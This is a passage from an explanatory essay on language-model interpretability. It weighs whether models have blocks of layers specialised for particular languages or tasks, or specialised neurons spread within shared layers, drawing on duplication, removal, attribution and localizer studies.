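Tamo and colleagues also summarise several 2024 studies of language-specific neurons. Tang and colleagues found clusters of neurons that respond selectively to particular languages. Wang and colleagues found that language-specific activity is stronger in the input and output layers than in the middle layers. The Arabic experts in Command A+ are similar, since each is only one part of a layer.

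*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) proposes locating such differences by counting how often each layer uses each expert for Hebrew and for English, then calculating the cosine between the two lists of counts. A value near 1 is supposed to mean that the layer treats both languages alike. But counts can't be negative, so the cosine can be high even when the layer uses its experts differently for each language. If a layer used four experts 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of the time for Hebrew and 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the time for English, the cosine would still be 0.92.

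A model with a separate organ for each form of input would look quite different from one with a shared middle:

```
separate organs:   read in → English block → Chinese block → code block → write out
shared middle:     read in any form → shared layers → write out any form
```

If each language had its own block of layers, English text should be able to skip the Chinese block without much damage. Nobody appears to have found such a block. The results for languages fit the second design much better. Its early and late layers are stages because every input has to pass through them, though they can still contain neurons for particular languages.

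The same reasoning applies to the translation organ that Ng imagined for Base64, which would have to be an early block that is necessary for Base64 but not for plain English. In the removal experiments, removing the first layer also ruined ordinary text, so any Base64 neurons in that layer share it with neurons that everything depends on. The question is still open for the next few layers. A simple test would be to remove each early layer in turn and ask the same questions in English and in Base64.

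### Arithmetic and emotions

A shared middle would still leave room for Ng's other reading of "data types", in which separate blocks serve different tasks. Showing this would take a double dissociation, which the block in Ng's 72-billion-weight model can't provide, because he chose it for improving both of his tests. The other results are:

| Model and method | Mainly affects maths | Mainly affects the other task |
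|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, duplication | the arithmetic patch | none reported |
| Qwen3-4B, duplication | layers 21 to 27 | none, since layers 7 to 15 help both |
| Qwen3.5-27B, duplication | none, since the best block helps both | none, since the best block helps both |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, removal | layer 23 | none reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, removal | layers 15 and 18 | none reported |

The table compares mathematics with judging emotions in the duplication experiments and with factual recall in the removal experiments. Every selective effect is on mathematics. If models had organs for various tasks, we might expect some changes to affect mainly the other task. We should see this one-sided pattern if mathematics tests are just more sensitive to any change in the model.

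Two of Ng's results for Qwen3.5-27B come close to a double dissociation, although they involve single layers. Repeating layer 10 mainly improved arithmetic scores, and repeating layer 33 mainly improved emotion scores. However, the first result comes from his 16-question tests and the second from his larger ones, where the unmodified model's emotion score may have been unusually low. Testing both changes on the same new questions would take little work.

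Researchers have not convincingly shown a double dissociation between blocks of layers. But few have looked for one with tests of similar sensitivity, so this is only moderate evidence that none exists.

### Specialised neurons in the same layers

The evidence for neurons is much stronger. Han and colleagues tested tasks in pairs of nearly identical problems, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For each feed-forward neuron, they estimated its importance as

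```
importance = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient
```

The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer depends on that neuron. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original and 1 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.5, its importance is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. The method selects neurons that respond to the relevant difference and affect the answer.

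The study compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. Overlap, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. At those rates, two lists of 1,000 neurons would share about 229 neurons if the tasks were in the same domain and about 58 if they weren't. Random lists would share only about one, so even tasks as different as arithmetic and social reasoning have some important neurons in common.

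The formal domain includes nine arithmetic tasks, and the social domain includes three tasks on emotions, such as working out how someone feels after winning a competition. Disrupting either domain's neurons did the most damage within that domain. This is a double dissociation, at least for the two domains as a whole, which the layer experiments lack.

The study also helps separate tasks from forms of input. Some of its arithmetic problems use digits, and others write the same kind of sum in words. Both versions relied on many of the same neurons, so those neurons can't be responding only to digits.

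The method can miss neurons that would be part of a functional organ. A neuron that is essential for all subtraction may have the same activation on both problems in a pair, and its measured importance is then zero. Han and colleagues also measured importance only at the last token before the answer. They would therefore miss neurons that process the numbers earlier in the prompt, and could miss a whole arithmetic block that works there. This may be one reason why so many of the selected neurons are in mid-to-late layers.

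The results depend on how researchers choose the neurons. According to Han and colleagues, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) identified units that respond selectively to language and showed that language tasks depend on them. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a localizer, a brain-imaging method that compares activity under two conditions. Extending the localizer to reasoning gave mixed results.

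Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up on those results in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which studied eleven language models and five that also accept images. To find units for understanding other people's beliefs, they compared activity on ten stories about false beliefs with activity on ten stories about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then set the most active 1% of units to zero.

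Setting the selected units to zero did no more damage than setting randomly chosen units to zero. On one set of maths problems, disabling the least active units did more harm than disabling the most active ones. In all three tests of social understanding, the units for mathematics mattered more than the units for social understanding.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Jamaa and colleagues selected units by activity, while Han and colleagues selected them by their estimated effect on the answer. Unlike Han and colleagues, Jamaa and colleagues took their units from the outputs of whole layers, so each unit was a coordinate of the residual stream. Layers share this stream, so there is little reason to expect each coordinate to serve a single task, even if the model has specialised neurons. Jamaa and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer that a region is an organ just because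 it is active during a task.

### Why specialised parts needn't form blocks

A layer is wide enough to do many kinds of work at once. The models in Han and colleagues' study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, or tens of thousands per layer. If a few hundred of a layer's neurons serve arithmetic and a few hundred others serve social reasoning, the model has specialised neurons without having a specialised layer. The "reasoning heads" that Song and colleagues reported in Qwen3-8B would also be specialised components within a layer, if they do what the name suggests.

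Such scattered neurons could even produce task-specific patches in a duplication map. In this made-up example, each task has 150 neurons spread over six layers:

| Layer | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic neurons | 5 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Emotion neurons | 30 | 50 | 40 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Duplicating layers 22 to 24 runs 130 arithmetic neurons and 65 emotion neurons a second time, while duplicating layers 20 to 22 repeats 55 arithmetic neurons and 120 emotion neurons. If the gain depends on how many relevant neurons run again, the arithmetic and emotion maps have different bright regions and the two blocks show a rough double dissociation, even though every layer serves both tasks and no block has to work as a whole.

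Training might also favour this arrangement because predicting a single word can require several kinds of computation at once. Han and colleagues give the example of a detective novel, where the next word can depend on logic, an understanding of motives and some physics. They suggest that separate neurons keep these computations from interfering with one another. Separate blocks of layers would also prevent interference, but they would run in a fixed order. If the arithmetic block came after the emotion block, it could use conclusions about emotions, but the emotion block couldn't use the result of a calculation in the same forward pass. Eight layers devoted to arithmetic would also contribute little to most text. Neurons side by side in the same layers avoid both problems, although nobody has shown that models develop them for this reason.

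An experiment on GLM-4.7 could distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers would identify the arithmetic neurons in layers 35 to 42, then duplicate the block and hold all its other feed-forward neurons at their average activation on the second pass. If arithmetic improved as much as with ordinary duplication, the gain would come from that small group of neurons. If the gain disappeared, the reason might only be that holding so many neurons at their average made the hidden states unusual. To check this, researchers would repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen neurons held at their average.
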